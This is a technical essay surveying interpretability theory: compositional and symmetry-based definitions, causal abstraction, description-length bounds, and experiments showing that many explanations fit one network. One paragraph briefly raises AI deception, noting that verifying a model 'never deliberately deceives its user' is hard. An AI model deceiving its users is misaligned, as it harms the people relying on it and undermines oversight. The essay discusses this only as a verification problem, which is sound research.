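Tracing an input through a rule list is also a rewrite explanation. For a person aged 22 with two prior offences, the list predicts an arrest because both conditions of the second rule hold. The proof doesn't use the person's sex, so it covers both men and women. It guarantees the list's prediction, but not that the person will be arrested. Tull and colleagues stress this distinction between the structure of a model and the structure of the world because people often want to act on an explanation.

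### Why a diagram gives attention heads no meaning

In Tull and colleagues' diagram of a transformer's attention head, the steps that compare queries with keys and mix the values are fixed operations. We know what these operations do, but they are the same in every head. Heads differ in the learned maps that produce the queries, keys and values and write the result back. The diagram shows these maps only as boxes labelled q, k, v and o.

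The diagram is also the same before and after training. A head with random weights has queries and keys too, so these words describe a box's place in the architecture but not what the head has learned. We can only learn that by studying the trained weights and how the head behaves.

Suppose researchers conclude that a head "attends to the previous word". This is informative, but many different functions fit the description, because it leaves open what the head copies from the previous word and what it writes to the stream. It therefore doesn't satisfy compositional faithfulness with a small ε. Listing the head's weights would specify the function exactly, but few people would call that an explanation.

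The head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Gauderis and colleagues point out that studying only heads can't capture a mechanism that spans several heads or occupies only part of one. The induction circuit, for example, uses two heads.

Tull and colleagues doubt that researchers will find rich interpretations for the parts of already trained networks. They argue that there is no reason to expect a network to use the same concepts as people, and that dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, tends to make it spread information over many neurons. The point about dropout is an objection to interpreting single neurons, but a weaker one to interpreting features that are themselves spread over many neurons, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. The point about concepts applies to both. For high-stakes uses, such as decisions about loans or bail, they advise building a compositionally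 interpretable model from the start, despite the extra effort.

### Interpretability defined by symmetries

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines interpretability relative to a user. A function is interpretable to a user if translating its output into the user's terms gives the same answer that the user would work out from the translated input. By this definition, the |x| network is interpretable to anyone who has learned to drop the minus sign from a negative number.

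The definition is very permissive. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that, for any function, some translation and some user make the routes agree. The definition is also impractical to check directly because there can be too many possible inputs. Even an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds three requirements. The model should keep only the information its task needs, use terms in the same sense as the user, and belong to a class of functions the user can reason about. The paper formulates all four conditions as symmetries, meaning that something stays the same under a transformation. The last requirement makes interpretability depend on the user. For example, a user can follow |x| if they can reason about two straight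 pieces joined at zero, but not if they can reason only about straight lines.

They object that earlier definitions, including that of Tull and colleagues, provide no formal way to verify that a model is interpretable and no principles for designing an interpretable one. The first objection seems logically right to me, because a definition that accepts a false label on an unexamined box can't be used to verify interpretability.

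 Compositional faithfulness goes some way towards an answer, because one can measure the distance d for each box.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) reduces the symmetries to three and turns each into a computable quantity. One symmetry requires that the output change only when some concept shared with the user changes. The paper tests this near a given input by checking whether the directions in which the output changes are combinations of the directions in which the concepts change. Suppose a model outputs z₁ + 0.1·z₂ and the only shared concept is z₁. The output then depends slightly on z₂, which is outside the user's vocabulary, and the measured violation is 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.01.

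A score of zero everywhere would not prove that the concepts determine the output. Suppose the only concept is the distance from zero, |x|, and the model outputs x. A line has only one direction, so the test finds no violation at any x other than zero. Yet 3 and −3 have the same distance from zero and get different outputs. Designers can avoid this problem by building a model that computes its output from the concepts alone. The symmetry then holds for every input and every setting of the weights.

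It is harder to ensure that the model's concepts mean the same as the user's. According to Barbiero and colleagues, existing methods assume this match, encourage it during training or repair it afterwards, and it is an open question how to build it in efficiently at scale. The symmetry definition therefore has the same gap as the "banana" labels, because the link between a term and its human meaning depends on people's judgement.

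Barbiero and colleagues find that four approaches in mechanistic interpretability satisfy none of the three symmetries. These are circuits, sparse autoencoders, transcoders and causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple algorithm predicts the effects of interventions on a network. Their main reason is that the model can still use any information in its internal values, including information that the explanation leaves out.

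Gauderis and colleagues reply that strict symmetries are useful for designing new models but hard to apply to existing ones, which may not satisfy them. They prefer to place every model on a scale, and they say their own principles recover counterparts of the four symmetries. They don't prove this, and one of the correspondences looks doubtful. They infer that a user can predict outputs because explanations compose, but somebody can understand each of a million boxes without being able to combine them. Gauderis and colleagues themselves warn that an interpreter can't work through all the interactions in an exponentially large diagram.

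*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) raises two other objections to the symmetry definition. The definition doesn't specify how a violated symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an interpretability method. It also risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only for structure that people recognise and overlook other structure that affects what the model does.

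The streetlight objection applies to every definition that maps a model into human terms, including the two compositional ones. But a partial interpretation at least keeps the unexplained boxes in the diagram. If researchers label the two branches of the |x| network and leave the extra neuron ReLU(x − 5) blank, the blank box shows that they can't yet claim the output is |x| for every input.

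## Knowing the exact function and understanding the model

A blank box marks a part that nobody has interpreted, but its function may still be known. Anyone with the weights can see that the extra neuron computes ReLU(x − 5), and a language model's weights specify each of its neurons just as exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who could see every particle and move any atom at will. They can measure every internal value of a model, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number. Yet nobody believes that downloading a model's weights is enough to understand it. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have given different accounts of what is missing.

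### One function, three mechanisms

The networks ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x both compute |x|. We can call the first the splitting network, because it separates positive from negative inputs, and the second the doubling network. A lookup table with a row for every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000 gives the same answers on those inputs.

All three give the same outputs on these 2,001 inputs but produce them differently. For the input 3, the splitting network adds 3 and 0, the doubling network subtracts 3 from 6, and the table returns the entry in row 3.

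How the system computes its answers matters when a part fails or an input falls outside the tested range. Suppose a fault makes ReLU(x) always output zero. For the input 3, the splitting network now outputs 0 and the doubling network outputs −3. A fault in one row of the table changes one answer and doesn't affect the other 2,000. Without any fault, both networks give the right answer for the input 1,001, but the table has no row for it. Someone who knows only that the system computes absolute values on the tested inputs can't predict any of this.

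The weights of a network give us its mechanism as well as its function. In a network with two neurons, we can read off from the weights whether it splits or doubles. In a network with billions of weights, we could in principle follow every multiplication and still not understand what was going on. So if understanding a network means knowing its mechanism, it must mean knowing the mechanism under some better description than the list of weights.

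### What the weights leave out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their position the explanatory view. A network that generalises has picked up regularities in its training data, and on this view its internal computation is already an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can try to extract. They judge an explanation by its explanatory faithfulness, which is how well its intermediate steps match the network's own. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the network even if it predicts every output correctly.

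Matching values doesn't establish what the values represent. To determine that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Harding (2023), which we can apply to the left neuron of the splitting network. First, the neuron's value carries information about how far the input lies above zero. Second, the network uses that information, since erasing it makes the outputs for positive inputs wrong. Third, the value can misrepresent the input. If we set the neuron to 3 while the input is −3, the output rises from 3 to 6 because the network adds a distance above zero that the input doesn't have.

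The full list of a network's weights and operations is a perfectly faithful explanation, since every intermediate value it yields is the network's own. Someone can have this list and still not understand the network, so understanding must require more than faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good explanation must also suit the person who receives it. What suits them depends on the concepts they start with and on what the explanation is for, since a guarantee requires more precision than a crude intervention does.

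David Marr, who studied vision, had earlier distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level its representations and the steps it performs on them, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry out those steps. The three ways of computing |x| are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. On Marr's account, we know nearly everything about implementation from the weights, but the other two levels remain open.

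Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that we can apply Marr's levels only trivially to a trained network that nobody has interpreted, by calling its internal vectors the representations and the whole computation from input to output the algorithm. So the levels describe what kind of answer to look for, but give little help in finding one. We also can't expect to work out the higher levels by examining the lowest level part by part. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) report in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that circuits in the brain rarely correspond one to one with the functions they implement.

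Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides the missing knowledge differently, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. Each can exist without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the resulting error.

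Creel argues that we can trace how thousands of neurons in a trained image classifier respond to a picture and still not know how the learned algorithm arrives at its answer. The classifier then lacks functional transparency. Tracing more doesn't necessarily help. A computer-aided proof may have thousands of cases that are each easy to check but together would take more than a lifetime to check by hand. We also learn little about the paths that other inputs take by tracing just one.

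The lookup table is a problem for this account. We know which algorithm it uses (find the row and return the entry), how the code does this, and what happened in any run. Yet someone could know all this without noticing that the entries are absolute values. Creel compares functional and run transparency with Marr's two lower levels, but none of the three forms of transparency corresponds to Marr's top level, where this fact belongs.

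Some neuroscientists propose to understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule, and to treat its particular computations as consequences of these. They prefer this description because it is shorter. The code that defines and trains an image classifier can be under 100 lines long, while the trained network has millions of weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) objects that the description must also include the training data. Many vision networks learn from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, so our account of how vision works would have to include the whole collection.

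A short description of how a network is trained can also leave its mechanism unclear. In the experiments with absolute values, making the inputs sparser was enough to turn neurons with one role each into polysemantic ones. Elhage and colleagues had to inspect the trained networks to find out how this small change had altered the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but not obviously easier to understand.

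A last account links understanding to the ability to answer new questions. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation fruitful if it assigns high probability to data that were unavailable when it was devised. Someone who understands the splitting network can say, without running it, that its output is never negative, that doubling the input doubles the output, and that removing the left neuron makes the output wrong only for positive inputs.

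Anyone with the weights and a computer can also answer new questions, such as what the output is for 812.5, by running the network. To separate understanding from possession of the weights, this account has to concentrate on questions that a few runs can't settle, such as whether any real input gives a negative output. The kind of question also matters because someone who wrongly believes that the doubling network splits its input will still predict every output correctly. Only questions about faults or internal values will expose the mistake.

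The last of these accounts is probably the most useful for guarantees, because a guarantee is an answer to a question about many inputs at once. But this account describes what understanding lets people do without specifying what they need to know to do it.

### A microprocessor with no missing data

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data lead to understanding. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game system. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire.

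Engineers already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out (such as an adder), and stores the result. Jonas and Kording could therefore apply popular neuroscience methods to the chip and compare the findings with how it actually works.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games. These transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", and the finding is unlikely to carry over to other games. An analysis of the wiring diagram sorted the transistors into several types, although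 the chip contains only one physical type. Jonas and Kording conclude that such methods reveal structure in the data but do not come close to explaining how the processor works.

Engineers hardly mention transistors when they explain the chip. They describe registers, adders and instructions, each made of many transistors, and this lets people predict what the chip will do with a program they have never seen. Jonas and Kording also mention a test from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who suggested in 2002 that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. A repairer can't tell from a full list of transistors which function has failed.

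Two features of the study limit what it implies for neural networks. First, the experimenters used only three games, and they acknowledge that the results might have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. People who study neural networks can usually choose their inputs freely. Second, the chip had designers, so a tidy description of it existed before the experiment began. Trained networks aren't built from such a description, so when researchers fail to find one, it may not exist.

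A similar gap appears in work on language models. According to Vilas and colleagues, many studies find a component that affects a behaviour without describing what operation it performs. They cite Hase and colleagues, who showed that locating the layers where a GPT model carries a fact doesn't guarantee that intervening on those layers will edit the fact as intended.

### Computer-checked proofs

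Mathematicians now face a similar puzzle. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of an n-by-n table in a number of operations polynomial in n. The proofs establish that no circuits of polynomial size can compute the permanent. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the circuit's size must be at least about exp(k·(log n)^(4/3)) by Anthropic's proof and exp(k·(log n)^(5/4)) by OpenAI's, for some constant k > 0. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial.

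In *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic posted a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. No human mathematician had yet gone through the argument, so Lean had confirmed every step when perhaps nobody could have explained why the theorem was true. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't require knowing the idea behind it, just as running a network doesn't require understanding how it works.

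Theoretical computer scientists already treat the gap as a practical problem. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in the field, writes that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. It expects that such people would mostly be unable to explain their results well, or to say why they study the problem and what to try next. The committee therefore requires a 20-to-30-minute video with every paper, which in effect tests whether authors understand their work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask authors to present the key ideas and main difficulties in a way that reflects their own understanding, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

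The parallel is limited in a way that matters for AI safety, because mathematicians want proofs partly for the ideas in them, whereas someone who depends on a network may want only the certainty. If Lean accepted a proof that a certain network never outputs a negative number, the guarantee would hold even if nobody could follow the proof. But somebody would still have to understand the statement that Lean had checked. That is easy for "the output is never negative" but much harder for "the model never deliberately deceives its user", because writing the second statement down may already require some idea of what deception would look like inside the model.

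### Counting the bits in an explanation

Gauderis and colleagues try to quantify what makes one description better than another. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which statisticians use to choose between models of data. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the model and then state the data with its help. In interpretability, the trained network takes the place of the data and the explanation takes the place of the model. The explanation's length measures its complexity, and the extra bits needed to correct it measure how unfaithful it is. Since the network's function is fully known, Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation that stays faithful to within a chosen tolerance, rather than trading complexity off against faithfulness.

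Nobody can directly count the bits in what a person understands, so they bound the number from above:

L(explanation) ≤ representation cost + interpretation cost.

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the function in each box. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how those functions translate into human terms.

The commuting condition makes the explanation of the whole diagram equal to the human description of the function the diagram computes. Descriptions of that function and of the translation are therefore enough to produce the explanation, so the explanation needs no more bits than those two descriptions together. The wiring and the boxes determine the function because the model is a functor, so the function needs no more bits than they do. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

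Apart from a small overhead for joining descriptions, the steps are sound if L means the length of the shortest description. The bound also requires people's terms to combine, so that an explanation of the whole diagram follows from explanations of its boxes. This is because the proof uses a translation of the whole diagram's function, while the interpretation cost counts only the translations of the individual boxes. Tull and colleagues noted that most of the terms people use to explain AI don't obviously combine in this way.

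The left side of the bound also depends only on the function. The splitting and doubling networks both compute |x|, so the commuting condition gives them the same overall explanation, with the same length. Any difference between their mechanisms appears on the right side, which measures one particular route to the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues set out to reduce the right side.

### A classifier in three diagrams

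They reduce it by compressive refinement, which replaces a diagram with another that computes the same function at no greater representation cost. The strict version replaces each box with a smaller diagram that computes exactly what the box did. A looser version requires only that the whole diagram match the original's function within a tolerance. This would let us replace the doubling network with the splitting one, but Gauderis and colleagues warn that parts of the original may then have no counterpart in the new diagram.

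Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight, and they compare three diagrams. The simplest has a single box that connects every feature to every score. In the shared diagram, a box f turns the first 32 features into four hidden values, a box g computes the animal scores from these, and a box h computes the colour scores from the same hidden values and the other 32 features. In the separated diagram, h no longer receives the hidden values.

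| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Shared | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Separated | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

The last step removes one wire and eight weights, which saves 16 + 64 = 80 bits. Whether it preserves the function depends on what those weights were. If u stands for the four hidden values and v for the other 32 features, the box h computes

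h(u, v) = Au + Bv,

where A contains the eight weights. Deleting them leaves the function unchanged only if Au = 0 for every u that f can produce. The simplest case is that all eight weights are zero. If they can be as large as 0.01 and the hidden values lie between −1 and 1, each colour score can change by up to 0.04.

If the classifier had instead learned to use animal features as evidence about colour, because most of the polar bears in its training data were white, the weights in A would be large, and deleting them would remove something the classifier does. The saving would still be exactly 80 bits. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that the learned functions were already separate and only the diagram was entangled. For a trained network, somebody would have to check this. The step from the single box to the shared diagram needs a similar check, since it is exact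 only if the 64 weights from the last 32 features to the animal scores are zero.

Still counting 16 bits per box or wire and 8 per weight, we can get well below 1,744 bits. In the separated diagram, f and g are linear and nothing else uses the hidden values, so we can multiply them out into one box with 2 × 32 = 64 weights instead of 136. The new diagram has 7 boxes and wires and 128 weights, which takes 112 + 1,024 = 1,136 bits. It computes the same function but leaves out the four hidden values, which the network does compute. Gauderis and colleagues don't propose this step, since refinement splits boxes and doesn't merge them. But it shows that a shorter description can be a less faithful account of the mechanism. They do call their bit counts naive, and say that the direction of the inequality matters more than the constants.

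### Whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand

A refinement that saves representation bits might produce boxes that people find harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues address this with their parsimony criterion, under which a refinement lowers the total cost if and only if it reduces representation cost by at least as much as it raises interpretation cost.

This is true, but it follows directly from defining the total as the sum of the two costs. If one cost falls by 80 and the other rises by at most 80, the total doesn't rise. The explanation itself doesn't get shorter, because an exact refinement leaves the function unchanged and so, by the commuting condition, leaves the overall explanation unchanged too. Only the upper bound falls. The refinement can improve how people reach the explanation, which may be what they care about, but they can't use the criterion to tell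 whether it has done so until somebody measures the interpretation cost.

A corollary removes this need only if short codes already go with what people find easy, which is what we wanted to find out. Under the corollary, every compressive refinement meets the criterion if the code is comonotonic, meaning that whenever the code makes one model's representation no longer than another's, that model's interpretation cost is no higher either. The proof takes one line. The refinement doesn't raise the representation cost, so by assumption it doesn't raise the interpretation cost, and the total can't rise.

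The choice of code can decide which network has the shorter description. Elhage and colleagues' polysemantic network for computing 100 absolute values had 40 neurons and thus 8,000 weights, excluding biases. A readable alternative, with two dedicated neurons for each input, has 200 neurons and 40,000 weights, of which only 400 are nonzero. If every weight takes 8 bits, the polysemantic network takes 64,000 bits and the readable one 320,000. Suppose instead that we list only the nonzero weights, with 8 bits for the value and 16 for the position. The readable network then takes 9,600 bits, and the polysemantic one takes 192,000 if all its weights are nonzero. The two networks compute only approximately the same function, but that difference doesn't cause the reversal. Gauderis and colleagues recommend codes that favour sparse and hierarchical models, which here would favour the readable network.

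Description length is also only one of several measures of simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and note that these measures can rank explanations differently. Storing the lookup table for |x| takes about 20,000 bits, since each of its 2,001 entries needs up to 10 bits. But a one-line program can print the whole table, so by the last measure the table is almost as simple as the formula. We therefore can't use this measure to determine whether a system follows a rule or has memorised the answers. It also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge is a poor model of a human being.

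The hope for a comonotonic code rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The opposite case would be a model that relies heavily on alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which nobody can translate into terms that people understand. People could learn concepts that are merely new with effort and good teaching, but no amount of either would let them learn alien concepts.

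Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they say they give no arguments for it. They also leave others to define "most" and to specify which intelligences the principle covers. They do offer an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently capable explainer can understand any other, given enough time and good tools. But simulation is a poor model for understanding, because a patient person with pencil and paper could simulate a language model step by step and understand it no better than someone who only has the weights.

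Even the weak form may not be enough for guarantees. People who understand most of a model's important behaviour may be able to steer and repair it. But to show that it will never do some particular thing, they would need to know that the part they don't understand can't cause it.

Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. A comonotonic code merely makes compression track interpretability, and if a model's parts have no simpler interpretation, the absence of a successful compressive refinement will indicate that. This is reasonable, but researchers observe only that they have failed to find a refinement, and they may have searched badly. To conclude that none exists, they would need a proof, and no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object. They would also need to know that their code was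 comonotonic, since under any other code a failure to compress might reflect only the lengths that the code assigns.

Gauderis and colleagues point to earlier methods in which compression often gave interpretable results, but they don't test a trained model themselves. Their one worked example is the classifier, for which they give the sizes of the boxes but no weights. Whether a code is comonotonic depends partly on people, so finding out would require experiments in which people try to understand the compressed models.

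## Whether a matching algorithm is the network's algorithm

A description can be short and still leave out part of a network's mechanism, so researchers need another way to tell whether a network uses a proposed algorithm. They can change the network's internal values and check whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables predict the effects of matching interventions on the network.

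### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and we propose that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes s = 9. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set s to its value from the source, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

An interchange intervention does the same to the network. We run the network on the source and record the internal values that supposedly hold s. Then we run it on the base and overwrite those values with the recorded ones. If the output is 12, the network passes this test. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests it passes.

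A single pair of inputs is weak evidence. An algorithm that computes t = b + c and then adds a also outputs 12 when we swap in t from the source, because 1 + 11 = 12. If the source is (4, 5, 9) instead, swapping s still gives 12, but swapping t gives 15.

We also have to know which internal values hold s. In the tidiest case, which we can call the grouping network, one hidden neuron computes a + b, another copies c, and the output neuron adds the two. Training rarely produces anything so neat. Consider instead a mixing network with the hidden neurons

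h₁ = 2a + 2b − c and h₂ = 2c − a − b,

whose output h₁ + h₂ is again a + b + c. Both neurons have the value 3 on the base (1, 2, 3). On the source (4, 5, 6), they have the values 12 and 3. Copying h₁ from the source gives an output of 15, and copying h₂ gives 6, so neither neuron holds s. But (2h₁ + h₂)/3 always equals s, and (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 always equals c. We can therefore translate the neurons' values into s and c, replace s by 9, and translate back to get h₁ = 15 and h₂ = −3. The output is then 12.

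This translation is called an alignment map. It has to be invertible so that we can convert back to the network's own values after the swap. Nobody can write the map by hand for larger networks, so a method called distributed alignment search trains it by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

### Abstraction as a commuting square

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, put these ideas into the language of functors. They call a way of using a model a query. One query asks what the model outputs, and another asks what it outputs when somebody fixes a particular variable. A model assigns a function to each query, and this assignment is a functor. An abstraction pairs each query Q_H about the high-level model with a query Q_L about the low-level one. It also needs a map τ from low-level values to high-level values, such that

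τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ.

One of their examples is a petition with 99 voters. The low-level model records every vote and the total. The high-level model records only how many people voted yes in each of three groups of 33, and whether the petition got more than 49 votes. Suppose the groups cast 20, 16 and 15 yes votes. We can add up the individual votes to get 51, then translate this into "accepted". Or we can first translate the votes into the three group totals, then use the high-level model to compute the result, which is also "accepted". If the two routes agree for every query, τ is a natural transformation between the two functors.

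Queries can correspond in two directions. In a downward abstraction, each high-level query has one low-level counterpart, so "fix the first group's total" becomes "fix the first 33 votes". This works until we specify which values to fix. Then the correspondence has to run upwards, from low-level queries to high-level ones, because 33 people can cast exactly 20 yes votes in 573,166,440 ways, all of which set the total to 20. Lorenz and Tull prove that filling in specific values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one, provided every high-level value has some low-level counterpart.

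Several existing definitions are special cases that differ in their queries. Some fix variables at arbitrary values, some only at values that occur for a real input (as interchange interventions do), and some compare several hypothetical situations at once. An alignment map can be expressed as a change of coordinates followed by an ordinary abstraction. Abstractions also compose, so if a circuit abstracts a network and an algorithm abstracts the circuit, the algorithm abstracts the network. Most of this reorganises existing ideas, and many of the proofs follow almost directly from the definitions. Lorenz and Tull credit Englberger and Dhami with independently describing causal abstractions as natural transformations in a narrower setting.

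The remaining results concern a stricter notion, component-level abstraction. Agreement on queries means that the algorithm predicts the results of interventions. At the component level, each step of the algorithm must also correspond to a piece of the network's wiring that carries it out. For example, suppose we add two neurons to the grouping network, one computing a and the other −a, and connect both to the output. Their contributions cancel, so fixing s still has exactly the predicted effect. But the algorithm's last step, s + c, no longer has a counterpart in the wiring, because the part of the network that produces the output now also takes in a.

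Their characterisation theorem gives the condition under which an abstraction that assigns separate groups of neurons to separate variables extends to the component level. For deterministic models such as neural networks, every path from one variable's neurons to another's must pass through the neurons of the second variable's immediate inputs. The altered grouping network fails this condition because a path runs from a to the output without passing through s or c. The theorem assumes that the abstraction covers every variable the algorithm computes, not just its final answer.

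The result could make checking easier. An algorithm with 20 intermediate variables has 2²⁰ (more than a million) sets of variables we could intervene on. If the wiring satisfies the condition, we only need to check the algorithm's components one at a time to establish agreement under all those interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many interesting abstractions satisfy the condition. Transformers look like a hard case because the residual stream carries information past almost every component.

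### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

None of this limits how complicated an alignment map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, causal abstraction is almost uninformative about a network. Under five assumptions, and with interventions restricted to values that arise from real inputs, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

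The digit example illustrates the proof. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so a hidden layer that has a different state for each one uses only 1,000 of its infinitely many possible states. We choose a map that gives these states new coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own. We then assign one coordinate to the algorithm's variable. Since this coordinate identifies the input, it determines the variable's value, whatever the variable is.

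A swap combines this coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. If the two inputs differ, no ordinary run of the network produces the combination, so we can choose the map to send it back to any unused hidden state. We pick one from which the rest of the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), any unused state that leads to the output 12 will do. The map is in effect an answer table with 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

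Each assumption has a job in the argument:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, which leaves unused states to choose from. This holds for text and digital images.
- No two inputs lead to the same state in any layer. The grouping and mixing networks violate this, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same hidden values. No map can recover b + c from them.
- From every layer, each possible answer is reachable from some state, with a strictly higher score than the other answers.
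- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm with the same outputs.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely represents different inputs differently, but they acknowledge that some networks can't produce every answer.

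The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from simple rotations to reversible neural networks with several layers. In one task, a small network had to classify whether two pairs of objects either both matched or both differed. With linear maps, an algorithm that first checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third. A researcher might take this as evidence of where the network makes the comparison. But with non-linear maps, the same algorithm fitted every layer nearly perfectly. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

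The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy.

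These random models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the algorithm isn't a causal abstraction of them in the strict sense. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives the same poor answers as before. The perfect score therefore reflects runs with a swap, in which the trained map can put the model into a state that yields the right name because the map itself has learned the task.

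Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting choice as a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but if we allow any map, we learn nothing from a match. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable off a network's internal values. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

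### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the trouble arises even without exotic maps. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively and took groups of neurons as they are, without any change of coordinates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For instance, a network can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ. A mechanistic explanation should tell us which method the network uses and where.

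Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the second, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that passed every interchange test. They tried only two algorithms, but both fitted perfectly, and they found 159 ways of locating them in the network.

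Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping to an algorithm. The circuit counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

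These counts may overstate the ambiguity, because a network can contain the same mechanism twice, and both locations are then correct. XOR also has only four noise-free inputs, so an explanation has few tests to pass. When the experimenters trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling significantly after four gates. Still, the ambiguity is real when two different algorithms pass every test in the same network. At a larger scale, the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

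### Allowing only linear maps

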